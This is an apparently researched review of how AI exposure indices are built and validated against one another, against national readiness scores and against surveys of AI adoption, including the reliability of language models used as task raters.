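# Testing AI exposure indices against national readiness scores and observed AI adoption

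## What does an AI exposure index measure, and what would count as validating it?

An AI exposure index is a set of scores estimating how much of the work in a task, occupation, industry or country current AI could do or substantially speed up. Economists began building these indices in the 2010s, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the OECD and the World Economic Forum now use them to discuss which workers and countries AI is likely to affect. A high score means that AI could change much of the work, not that anyone has started using AI for it or that jobs will disappear.

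Different methods of measuring AI exposure can rank occupations very differently. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) lists the most exposed occupations under several indices. Genetic counsellors top one list, marine engineers another and survey researchers a third. There are no known correct scores to compare these with, so researchers check them against national rankings of AI readiness, surveys that ask firms and workers whether they use AI, and records of what people ask chatbots to do. How much such a check can show depends on how the scores were produced.

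### From tasks to occupations to countries

Nearly all of these indices follow the task-based approach, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that in the standard model, a firm must complete every task to produce anything, and it assigns each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. A new technology can therefore take over some tasks in a job but not others.

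The tasks usually come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, abilities and working conditions of roughly a thousand occupations. How specifically a task is described can affect its score. Casino cashiers and online merchants share the broad O*NET activity of executing financial transactions, but *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cashier presumably does this in person while the merchant needs only a computer. A rater who saw only the broad activity would have to give both the same score.

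An occupation's score is an average of its task scores. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones. An occupation with two core tasks, scored 1 and 0, and two supplemental tasks, scored 0.5 each, would have an exposure of (2×1 + 2×0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.5. Other researchers weight each task by an estimate of the working time it takes.

Moving from occupations to a country takes one more average, this time weighted by employment. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, write it as

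n = Σ(c·e) / Σc

where e is the exposure of an occupation, c is the number of people in that country who work in it, and the sums run over all occupations. Suppose that farm work scores 0.15 and office work 0.45, and that there are no other jobs. A country with 60% of its workers on farms and 40% in offices gets 0.6×0.15 + 0.4×0.45 = 0.27. A country with 20% on farms and 80% in offices gets 0.39. No task score differs between the two countries. The whole gap comes from where people work.

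Real differences in employment are larger than that. Murugan and colleagues find that office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Agriculture makes up 0.4%, 35% and 73% in the same three countries. Across the 141 countries in their data, national exposure runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance sector.

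The averages assume that tasks can be added up, but a single task that AI cannot do may delay all the others, so two occupations with the same average may face quite different changes. They also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks, under the same conditions, everywhere. An index that makes this second assumption gives a bookkeeper in Burundi the same score as a bookkeeper in Luxembourg.

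### Where the task scores come from

The oldest approach still in common use starts from human abilities. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) presented the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). It links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and playing strategy games, to the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations. Crowd workers judged how closely each application related to each ability. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities closely related to these applications. Seamans (2024) illustrates this with surgeons and slaughterhouse workers. Both need steady and dexterous hands, but surgery also depends on deductive reasoning and other problem-solving abilities, which are the ones the index links to AI. Slaughterers and meat packers rank in the 2nd percentile for exposure.

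*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) uses patents instead of opinions to measure exposure. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET task descriptions. Tasks with more overlap were rated as more exposed. This method has the advantage of starting from what inventors have worked on, though a match between two words can miss much of what a task involves.

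After ChatGPT, researchers turned to rating tasks directly. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge whether access to a large language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task is E1 if the model alone would achieve this, E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. Their main score, beta, counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. About 15% of US tasks passed with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% passed once the raters allowed for additional software. These scores describe the models of 2023, but they remain the benchmark for most newer indices.

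Using a language model as the rater is cheap, but its labels can be unstable, which makes them a poor basis for an index. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked models to label tasks without supporting evidence. When they changed only the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, more than 20% of the labels changed. When they supplied news reports, research abstracts and workplace descriptions, the figure fell below 1.6%, although stable labels can still be wrong.

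The ILO's 2025 index combines workers' judgements with a model's predictions. It starts from 29,753 tasks in Polish occupational data. A group of 1,640 workers judged a sample of 2,861 tasks, experts reviewed their answers, and the team then trained a model to predict scores for the remaining tasks. The index covers the occupations in ISCO-08, the international classification that most national statistical offices use, so it is convenient for comparing countries. Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* sorts the occupations into four rising "gradients" of exposure, plus "minimal exposure" and "not exposed". A summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about a quarter of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure and 3.3% are in the top category.

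All of these scores are fixed. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used surveys of workers to let the scores vary by country. The workers reported how often they use e-mail or spreadsheets at work, read professional journals, give presentations or do long physical work. The researchers used US data to estimate how these answers relate to the abilities in the AIOE, then applied the same relationships to workers in 53 economies. For another 55 countries without surveys, they predicted the scores from national characteristics. They attribute about 78% of the variation between countries to differences in the tasks people do, and 22% to the mix of occupations. If that is roughly right, the formula above, applied to fixed scores, misses most of the difference in exposure between rich and poor countries. However, several of the survey questions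 are about computer use, so the scores will partly reflect how digital a workplace already is.

### The Global Automation Atlas

Another way to make scores vary by country is to tell a language model which country to consider. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) did this for 18,797 O*NET tasks in 124 economies, or about 2.33 million task-country pairs. The rater was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. For each pair, it received a fixed set of instructions defining the categories, a short title for the task and one line naming the country.

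The instructions tell the model to assess the task in "typical production and institutional settings around 2026", meaning an ordinary workplace in that country. This excludes leading firms, isolated pilots and systems that depend on special support from donors or vendors. The technology must already be on the market or in wide use as open-source software, and must be cheap and reliable enough that an ordinary employer would use less labour on the task.

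The model chooses among four levels:

- Level 0: no credible way to automate the core of the task.
- Level 1: technology may help, but it does not materially reduce the labour needed.
- Level 2: technology can take over a meaningful part of the task, and people remain central.
- Level 3: technology can take over a large part of the task, or most of it.

Garg and colleagues count levels 2 and 3 as exposed. These levels cover 41.4% of all task-country pairs, most of them at level 2. The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

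"Exposed" has a wider meaning here than in the other indices, because the automation may come from machinery or ordinary software. A separate flag records whether AI is material to the automation. AI is not material if the task would still be automated in essentially the same way without the component that learned from data. For example, AI is material to a system that uses a language model to draft documents, but not to payroll software that follows fixed rules. The AI-material share, which is the percentage of exposed tasks flagged as AI-material, rises from roughly 35% in the poorest countries to more than 70% in the richest. The model also records the type of technology involved and whether it would mainly replace workers or assist them.

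Naming the country makes a large difference. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task-country pairs are exposed under the United States label but not under the local label, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies.

Three features of this design matter for the rest of the report. First, the model receives the country's name but no data about it. Any information it uses about electricity, wages or record-keeping in South Sudan comes from its training, and it could produce plausible scores largely from information about which countries are rich. The scores therefore need outside evidence more than most. Second, the national figure is the share of tasks on a common list, with no employment weights. It therefore measures something different from the formula n = Σ(c·e) / Σc, and two countries with identical workforces can get different results. Third, the list is American, and Garg and colleagues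 acknowledge that it cannot capture all local variation in work, especially informal work.

### Exposure, readiness, adoption and intensity of use

Much confusion about validation comes from treating four quantities as if they were one.

Exposure concerns the work AI could do, while readiness concerns the conditions that should make AI easier to adopt, such as internet access, skills and regulation. A country can be ready for AI but have little exposed work, or have many exposed office jobs but poor internet access. To compare the two, researchers most often use the IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) as the readiness measure.

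Adoption is actual use, usually expressed as the percentage of firms or people who use AI at all, though surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count as AI. Intensity is how much they use it. Murugan and colleagues compare their index with figures of both kinds. Microsoft publishes the percentage of working-age people who use generative AI tools, while the Anthropic figure is the amount of Claude use per 100,000 working-age people. Two countries can have the same intensity per head but different adoption. If 10% of people in one country send 20 messages a week each, and 40% in another send 5 each, both countries average two messages per person a week, but adoption is four times as high in the second.

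The Atlas does not fully separate exposure from adoption, because its definition already includes cost, reliability and what a typical employer would do. Eloundou and colleagues ask only whether the technology would save time at equal quality, and they make no prediction about adoption. A measure that includes local economic conditions should follow adoption more closely, so a better fit would not by itself show that the model's assessment of the technology was correct.

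### Why there is no answer key

Exposure is a claim about what would happen if a worker had access to AI. Researchers can test the claim for a single task by timing people with and without AI, and they have run many such trials. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments, but more than 70% of the experimental studies they reviewed cover simple, well-defined tasks. Nobody has timed all 18,797 tasks on the O*NET list, let alone in 124 economies, and the results would need updating with every new generation of models.

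Records of AI use are an imperfect measure of exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes usage as an "anchor rather than ground truth". Low use of Claude for a task may mean that AI does not help with it, but it may also mean that people have not yet tried it, that they use another company's product, or that they do the work through a specialist tool that Anthropic cannot see. Use does not prove exposure either, because the usual definition requires AI to save at least half the time a task takes, and people also use AI when it saves less.

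Part of the answer is also a matter of definition. No data could settle how much a task should count if AI could speed it up only with software that nobody has built yet. Eloundou and colleagues gave such tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the same 2023 scores with other weights and counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. For the same technology, the count was 5.5 million with no credit for such tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

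### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. They dealt with this by asking several smaller questions about how a measure behaves, and the terms they developed suit exposure indices well.

Most tests of an exposure index use one of three statistics. A correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. A rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares only how the two measures order the items. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a statistical model accounts for using other measures. In a straight-line model with a single predictor, it is the square of r, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variation. Doubling every score in an index would leave all three statistics unchanged, so they can support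 a claim that lawyers are more exposed than roofers but cannot show whether half or a quarter of a lawyer's work is exposed.

Convergent validity is agreement between measures that are meant to capture the same thing. Lewandowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between their survey-based scores and the original AIOE across broad US occupations. This shows that worker surveys can substitute for O*NET's descriptions of abilities. It is weaker evidence that either measure captures exposure, because both use the AIOE's ratings of how AI relates to each ability. Agreement is more informative when the two measures are made in different ways. Garg and colleagues similarly caution that language models may agree only because they share the same errors.

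A measure should also not correlate strongly with things it is not supposed to measure, a property called discriminant validity. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues correlate positively with most earlier measures of exposure to technology, but negatively with exposure to robots and with routine manual work, as one would want from a measure of exposure to language models. National averages do less well on this test. Murugan and colleagues report that the share of white-collar workers in a country accounts for 91% of the variation in their national index. The formula is built on employment, so this is not an error, but it means that anything that correlates with white-collar work across countries will also appear to correlate with AI exposure.

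An index has criterion validity if it predicts an independently observed outcome. Webb first tested the patent method on older technologies and found that employment and wages later fell in occupations highly exposed to software and industrial robots. For current AI, the obvious outcome to test against is use, but independent measures of use are hard to find. Anthropic's economists publish a measure of how far people use Claude for each O*NET task, but they set it to zero for any task that scored below 0.5 in the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Mouchel and colleagues show how this affects a test of those same ratings. When one task with recorded use and one without are picked at random from all the test tasks, the ratings put the used task higher with a probability of 0.77, counting ties as half. Among tasks that passed the filter, the probability was 0.54, barely better than chance,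 so most of the apparent success came from the filter. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, similarly rejects a hybrid score that mixes platform activity with theoretical exposure as independent evidence of adoption.

The most demanding of the four is incremental validity, which is how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses simpler measures. Garg and colleagues began with a model that predicts the share of European firms using AI from fixed exposure scores and national readiness. They then added their country-specific AI-material score and tested the model on each country after fitting it to the others. Adding the score reduced the prediction error in 19 of 23 countries. How impressive such a gain is depends on what the starting model included. Rich countries tend to have more office work, better infrastructure and more AI use, so if the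 starting model doesn't account for national income, almost any score that rises with income will seem to improve the prediction.

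## What does agreement between exposure indices show?

The most common way to check a new exposure index is to correlate it with older ones. This is easy because most indices score the same O*NET tasks or occupations, but the result is hard to interpret. Two indices may agree because both measure exposure well, because one reuses ratings or instructions from the other, or because both score office work high and manual work low, as almost any method would.

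### Correlations with older indices

Garg and colleagues compared the Atlas with the task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They averaged each task's labels across countries, giving larger economies more weight. Across 18,739 tasks, these averages had a correlation of 0.542 with GPT-4's ratings, so each set of scores accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other.

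The correlation with human ratings was higher, at 0.752, but it covers only 98 tasks. These tasks may be easier to rate than the other 18,641, so the higher correlation does not show that the Atlas is closer to human judgement than to GPT-4's. Testing that would require the correlation with GPT-4's ratings on the same 98 tasks.

A modest correlation is about what we should expect, because the Atlas also covers automation by machinery and ordinary software, while Eloundou and colleagues rated only what language models could do. The correlation of 0.542 could therefore arise because an index is poor or because it measures something different well.

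### Comparing like with like

The Atlas also records which of five kinds of technology would do most to automate each exposed task: physical machinery, software that follows fixed rules, systems that plan or schedule, systems that predict or classify, and systems that transform information, for example by drafting or translating text. Garg and colleagues could therefore compare each older index with the part of the Atlas that covers the same technology. They chose the pairs beforehand and used only the labels for the United States, because the older indices describe American occupations.

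The "foundation-model-like" share is the matching part for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. It covers tasks exposed mainly through systems that predict, classify or transform information, as language models do. The AI-material share is the matching part for the AIOE of Felten and colleagues, and the share exposed through physical machinery is the matching part for Webb's score based on robot patents.

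| Older index | Correlation with overall Atlas exposure | Matching part of the Atlas | Correlation with the matching part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 scores | 0.22 | Foundation-model-like share | 0.78 |
| Felten and colleagues, AIOE | 0.10 | AI-material share | 0.61 |
| Webb, robots | 0.05 | Physical machinery share | 0.72 |

Overall exposure correlates weakly with all three because it combines kinds of automation that affect different jobs. An assembly worker may be exposed to robots and a translator to language models, and both get high overall scores.

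The pattern in the table is better evidence than one high correlation would be. If Gemini, the model behind the Atlas, could distinguish only roughly between jobs that are easier and harder to automate, and assigned the kinds of technology more or less at random, its overall scores might still correlate with an older index, but splitting them by technology would not raise the correlations. In the table, each part of the Atlas correlates with the older index of the same technology much more strongly than the total does, which shows both convergent and discriminant validity.

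Still, this is not a very hard test. A task description usually shows whether the work involves handling objects or text, so a rater needs little knowledge of AI to tell robot work from language-model work. The comparison also uses only American labels, so it cannot test the Atlas's estimates of how exposure differs between countries, which are its main addition to earlier indices.

Webb's software-patent score, one of the older scores, does not fit the pattern. Garg and colleagues list the share exposed through software as its counterpart, but the correlation between the two is −0.33. The patent score is also negatively correlated with the share exposed through fixed-rule software (−0.14) and positively correlated with the share exposed through physical machinery (0.37). Garg and colleagues argue that the score mixes office software with factory automation because many software patents describe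 programs that control industrial equipment, and they left it out of the matched pairs for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, and splitting the patents into office and industrial ones would test it. Until someone does this, leaving the score out makes the agreement look closer than it does in the full set of comparisons.

### When a high correlation is bad news

How strongly two indices should agree depends on what each one covers. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of generative AI exposure for British jobs. Nine language models rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or carrying heavy objects, in each of 25 occupation groups. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each activity was to their job.

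The rank correlations with older indices rise as the technology gets closer to generative AI:

| Older index | Rank correlation with the British index |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2017), probability of computerisation | −0.58 |
| Webb, robots | −0.47 |
| Webb, software | −0.01 |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.21 |
| Webb, AI | 0.31 |
| Four measures closest to generative AI, including the AIOE | 0.75 to 0.80 |

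Frey and Osborne's scores, which estimate how likely computers are to take over each occupation, correlate at −0.58 with the British index but at +0.45 with overall exposure in the Atlas. The Atlas includes machinery and rule-based software, which the British index leaves out, so these correlations are not evidence against either index. Anyone who treated Frey and Osborne's scores as the standard would have accepted the Atlas and rejected the British index because of this difference in definition.

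A correlation can also be too high when a new index is meant to measure something different. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) set out to measure whether a worker could hand a task over to an AI agent, which in principle differs from exposure. For example, a language model can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign the report.

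Before collecting the ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a prediction that their occupation scores would correlate at between 0.40 and 0.80 with those of Eloundou and colleagues and with the AIOE. A lower correlation would have cast doubt on the index, and a higher one would have meant that it added little to exposure scores. The correlations were 0.93 and 0.89. Without an upper limit set in advance, 0.93 could easily have been mistaken for an excellent validation result. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño accepted that they had not produced a new ranking of occupations, and they now present the index's main contribution as its levels of delegation, its record of what prevents full delegation, and its coverage of many countries.

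*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses language models to score O*NET tasks on features that theory links to automation, such as how much training data exists and how far the work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words. The instructions were completely different from those of Eloundou and colleagues, yet the two sets of scores correlate at 0.72. Schaal takes this as evidence that rating tasks with language models is a robust method. But the correlation is equally consistent with the models relying on a general association between certain jobs and AI, and so producing much the same ranking whatever the instructions.

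### Same order, different amounts

Researchers also compare the raters behind a single index. In the British index, the rank correlation between any two of the nine models was between 0.74 and 0.92. But with the same tasks, instructions and survey weights, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

A rank correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, so models can rank jobs similarly but score very different numbers of them above a threshold. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only the ranks in their analysis.

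They also tested what makes the ranking change. Their reliability measure is 1 when repeated ratings put the activities in the same order. When they sent the same request to the same model several times, reliability was 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. It was 0.85 when they made small changes to the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reliability was 0.84 across versions of OpenAI's models and 0.75 across versions of Google's, about the same as across companies (0.76). A researcher who compared only the newest model from each company could miss much of the disagreement.

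The Delegation Divide shows that two sets of ratings can score well on an agreement statistic and still produce very different headline results. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task on a four-level scale, and their weighted kappa was 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises a two-level gap four times as heavily as a one-level gap. Yet Sonnet's ratings imply that 35.3% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable, while Haiku's imply 51.4%.

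Haiku generally gave higher ratings. A difference of one level lowers kappa only slightly, but it matters a great deal when it moves a task from "AI can assist" to "AI can do part of this alone". The published figure of 35.2% depends on a rule that uses the lower rating whenever the models' ratings differ, as they did on 32.5% of tasks. Each model gave mostly the same answers when the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks, so chance variation does not explain the gap between the models.

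Garg and colleagues ran a similar check on the Atlas. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the same instructions as Gemini, without naming a country, and compared the models' labels for 18,169 tasks. The models chose the same level for 48.1% of tasks and were within one level of each other for 95.0%. For 75.1% of tasks, they agreed on whether the task was exposed.

The last figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because 92.4% of labels in the Atlas's country-specific data are at level 0, 1 or 2. A rater who answered "level 1" every time would be within one level of all of those. The 75.1% figure is more informative, because the exposed share is the Atlas's main result, and it means that the two models disagree about roughly one task in four.

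Rewording the prompt changed the labels less than changing the model did. Gemini labelled 1,000 tasks using three paraphrases of the original prompt, and between 84.3% and 88.7% of tasks kept their status as exposed or unexposed. The labels from the three paraphrases were within one level of each other for 99.8% of tasks. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the Atlas runs Gemini at a temperature that lets its answers vary. These checks did not name a country either, so the stability of the country-specific labels remains untested.

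Changing how the prompt describes the rater can matter more than rewording the question. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated 1,500 tasks again with a default introduction that describes the model as a coding agent with tools. The share of tasks that Haiku rated at least partly delegable rose only from 54.9% to 56.2%, but Sonnet's rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. This brought the two models' totals close together, but both models agreed less with a human rating of some of the tasks. Sonnet's weighted kappa with the human rating fell from 0.85 to 0.61, and Haiku's from 0.79 to 0.75.

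Averaging over several models removes some of this variation. If a single rating has reliability ρ and the raters are interchangeable, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.75. For nine raters, the formula gives 6.75 / 7, or 0.96.

They also recommend running every analysis once for each rater, since an average can hide disagreement that affects the conclusion. Ratings from all nine models showed that pay had fallen in more exposed British occupations relative to less exposed ones. The result for job adverts depended on which model's ratings were used. Once the researchers accounted for remote work, seven models' ratings linked exposure to significantly more adverts after 2022 and two gave slightly negative estimates, so a study with only one rater could have reported either result.

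### Errors that all the raters share

Averaging does not help if every model makes the same mistake. Henseke and colleagues write the score that model r gives to an activity in an occupation as

G(r) = G* + b + δ(r) + u(r)

Here G* is the true exposure and b is an error common to all models. The term δ(r) is one model's consistent tendency, perhaps shared with others from the same company or generation, and u(r) is an error specific to a single rating. Averaging over many models shrinks δ and u but leaves b unchanged. If the true exposure is 0.3 and every model overstates it by 0.2, the average will settle near 0.5 no matter how many models the researchers add.

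The reliability of 0.96 does not rule out this problem, because the calculation treats b as part of the true score. A shared error can even raise the reliability. If all the models overestimate what AI can do for lawyers and underestimate what it can do for mechanics, their scores will agree more closely even though the ranking is wrong.

The indices probably share some errors. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include many articles about the jobs AI will affect and may include published exposure ratings. Eloundou and colleagues scored the same O*NET tasks that later researchers ask models to rate, so a newer model could partly be reproducing those scores. The rating instructions also overlap. The British index and the evidence-based ratings of Mouchel and colleagues both adapt the categories that Eloundou and colleagues devised, so any flaw in those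 categories could affect all three.

The training data of newer models may also include reports of how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues checked for this by comparing successive models from the same company. They looked at whether the later model gave higher ratings to activities that are common in conversations with Claude, after accounting for the earlier model's ratings. It did in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model may have been trained on reports of AI use, or it may be better at assessing the work. The first explanation would be a problem for tests of an index against chatbot records, because the ratings would already contain information about the outcome.

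When questions have known answers, researchers can measure correlated errors directly by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer. Exposure ratings cannot be checked against known answers, so the evidence is indirect. In the British index, 72% of the variation between raters was specific to particular ratings, 17% came from differences between versions of a company's models, and 11% came from differences between companies. This suggests that the models do not simply divide by company. But these figures cover only differences between the models, so an error that all nine share would not appear in them.

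Comparisons with human ratings are more useful. The British index has a rank correlation of 0.758 with the human version of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and 0.753 with the GPT-4 version. If the index mainly captured a bias peculiar to language models, we would expect it to agree better with the GPT-4 version. The similar correlations make a large bias of that kind less likely, but they do not rule out a mistake that people and models have both picked up from the same public discussion.

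Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño obtained a separate human rating for 300 of their tasks. Its weighted kappa with the models' combined rating was 0.85. The human raters put 50 of the tasks at the top of the scale, meaning that an agent could complete them in full. The combined model rating put 42 of those one level lower, on the assumption that a person would still have to do or check part of the work. Both models may have made the same error, but taking the lower of their two ratings also pushes the combined score down.

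It is also unclear whether the human raters were right. One of the paper's two authors led the group, which included students. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so it is impossible to tell how much the raters disagreed with each other. The researchers had planned to use three independent raters on 1,500 tasks.

Some checks measure only consistency, not accuracy. Garg and colleagues gave a second model the short explanations that Gemini had written for 1,000 of its labels, without the labels. In 99.0% of cases, the second model correctly worked out whether Gemini had called the task exposed. This shows that the explanations match the labels, but a mistaken label with a clear explanation would also pass the check.

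Older indices that do not rely on language models vary in how closely they agree with newer ones. The AIOE, which uses crowd workers' judgements, correlates at 0.80 with the British index and 0.89 with the delegation index. Webb's AI score, which comes from the text of patents, correlates with them at only 0.31 and 0.11. This may partly be because Webb's patents predate generative AI and describe a different technology. Age cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the AIOE also appeared before ChatGPT. It may matter more that the AIOE, like the newer indices, rests on judgements of what AI can do.

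### Replacing opinion with evidence

One proposed remedy is to have the model consult evidence before it rates a task. Mouchel and colleagues collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, along with 19,000 research abstracts. For each task, a search system found the most relevant documents, and a language model rated the task using those documents and O*NET's description of the working conditions. They used three models from different companies and also had each one rate the tasks without the documents.

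Five people then compared the original and evidence-based labels for 200 cases in which the evidence had changed the label, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the original in 24.3%. This is encouraging, but all five were either authors of the paper or members of their research group, and their agreement with one another was only moderate (a kappa of 0.36). They were also giving opinions about exposure, so the test shows that the new labels seem more reasonable to informed readers, but it cannot show that they are correct.

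The evidence also raised the correlation between occupation scores and recorded use of Claude, by 3.5%, 4% and 9.2% for the three models. The correlation with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues fell slightly. Mouchel and colleagues reasonably argue that new evidence ought to move the scores away from older ratings made without it, so lower agreement with an older index need not be a failure.

Their use of the Claude data is less convincing in another respect. Exposure is supposed to cover work that AI could do but that people have not yet given it, so a gap between exposure ratings and recorded use is normal. Yet they describe the ratings made without evidence, which were often far above recorded use, as inflated. The Claude measure is also not a fully independent check because, as explained above, it is set to zero for tasks that scored low in the 2023 ratings.

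Retrieved documents may not remove shared error either. News articles can exaggerate what AI does, and they are part of the same public discussion that models learn from in training. Coverage is also thin for many physical jobs, so the model must rely on its own judgement. The method clearly improves transparency, because a reader who doubts a label can check the documents behind it. Researchers can also rerun the ratings with newer documents as AI changes.

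Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño ran a similar test with a third Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to web search. Its weighted kappa with the combined rating of Sonnet and Haiku was 0.87 over 1,500 tasks, so web search did not lead to very different ratings. Opus rated exposure slightly higher than the other two did, whereas the models in the study by Mouchel and colleagues placed more tasks in the "no exposure" category than the 2023 ratings had. Because all three Anthropic models come from the same developer, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat the result only as a check of consistency.

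Another approach is to use evidence other than ratings. The Agentic Adoption Index, which Lee and colleagues published in 2026, measures how closely each O*NET task resembles about 888,000 files on GitHub that describe skills for AI agents. The AI Startup Exposure index relates occupations to the products that AI startups are developing. These sources have their own biases, since GitHub is mainly a site for programmers and startups build what they expect to sell. But these biases should have little to do with what a language model has read about the future of work. If a model gave high ratings to the same occupations that startups were building products for, shared training text would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement.

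## How reliable are the adoption figures that serve as the yardstick?

Agreement among exposure indices cannot show that people use AI more in exposed work. To test that, researchers need adoption figures, which come from surveys of firms and workers, company websites and chatbot records. Estimates from these sources differ on how much AI is used and sometimes on where it is used. If the adoption figures are poor, even an accurate index can correlate weakly with them.

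### One country, three adoption rates

At the end of 2025, the US AI adoption rate was about 18%, 41% or 78%, depending on the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three estimates.

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks and receives about 20,000 replies each time. It asks each business whether it uses AI in any of its functions and counts each firm once, so a bakery with four employees has the same weight as a supermarket chain.

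The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey run by academic economists, with 5,000 to 6,000 respondents. Workers answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" By May 2026 the figure had reached 45%, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

The 78% figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which asked 1,032 business executives which of seven kinds of AI their firms used. The bank weighted the answers by number of employees, so the figure estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI in some way.

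All three could be correct at once. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and 100 of its workers use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 33% of workers use it, and 70% of workers work for a firm that uses it.

American firms are similarly unequal in size. Those with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but only 27% of employment, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. The largest firms are the most likely to use AI. Allen considers these differences in sampling and counting the most likely main cause of the gaps.

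Differences in what is counted explain much of the gap between the workers' and executives' figures. If we count only large language models, the executives' figure falls from 78% to 54%, not far above the workers' 41%. It should still be somewhat higher, because it includes every employee of a firm that uses the technology, even those who never use it themselves.

Firm size explains much less of the gap between 18% and 78%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Census figure for February 2024 was 5.4% of firms, or about 9% when weighted by employment. If the same ratio held at the end of 2025, weighting would raise the 18% only to about 30%. A chart of newer Census data in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August 2026 adoption ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. A weighted average cannot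 exceed the rate among the largest firms, so no reweighting of these answers would bring the total near 78%.

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the respondents and the firms that agree to take part. The Atlanta Fed counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any technology on a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". Allen points out that executives may also feel some pressure to say their firms use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, about one respondent in ten answers "do not know".

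A change in the Census question shows how much wording can matter. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a factory that used ChatGPT to write job adverts could reasonably have answered no. After the bureau broadened the question, reported adoption rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, or 159%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, or 47%. These figures imply that manufacturing's rate went from about a fifth of the professional services rate to more than a third. Some of the increase may be real growth, but a researcher testing an index against the old series would have seen a much larger relative gap between the two industries.

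Fortunately, the surveys agree much better about where adoption is high than about how high it is. Allen gives late-2025 figures for these six industries, among others:

| Industry | Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Workers using generative AI (worker survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
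| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.94, so an exposure index would get a similar result against either one, even though the worker figures are roughly two to four times as high. Six broad industries are a small sample, but they suggest that the choice of survey affects correlations less than the gap in headline rates implies. The choice matters a great deal for claims about adoption levels, such as the claim that firms have taken up only half of AI's potential, because a different survey could give a very different share.

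None of the three headline rates measures how much people use AI. In the November 2025 worker survey, 41% used generative AI for their jobs at all, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week.

### Executives and statistical offices

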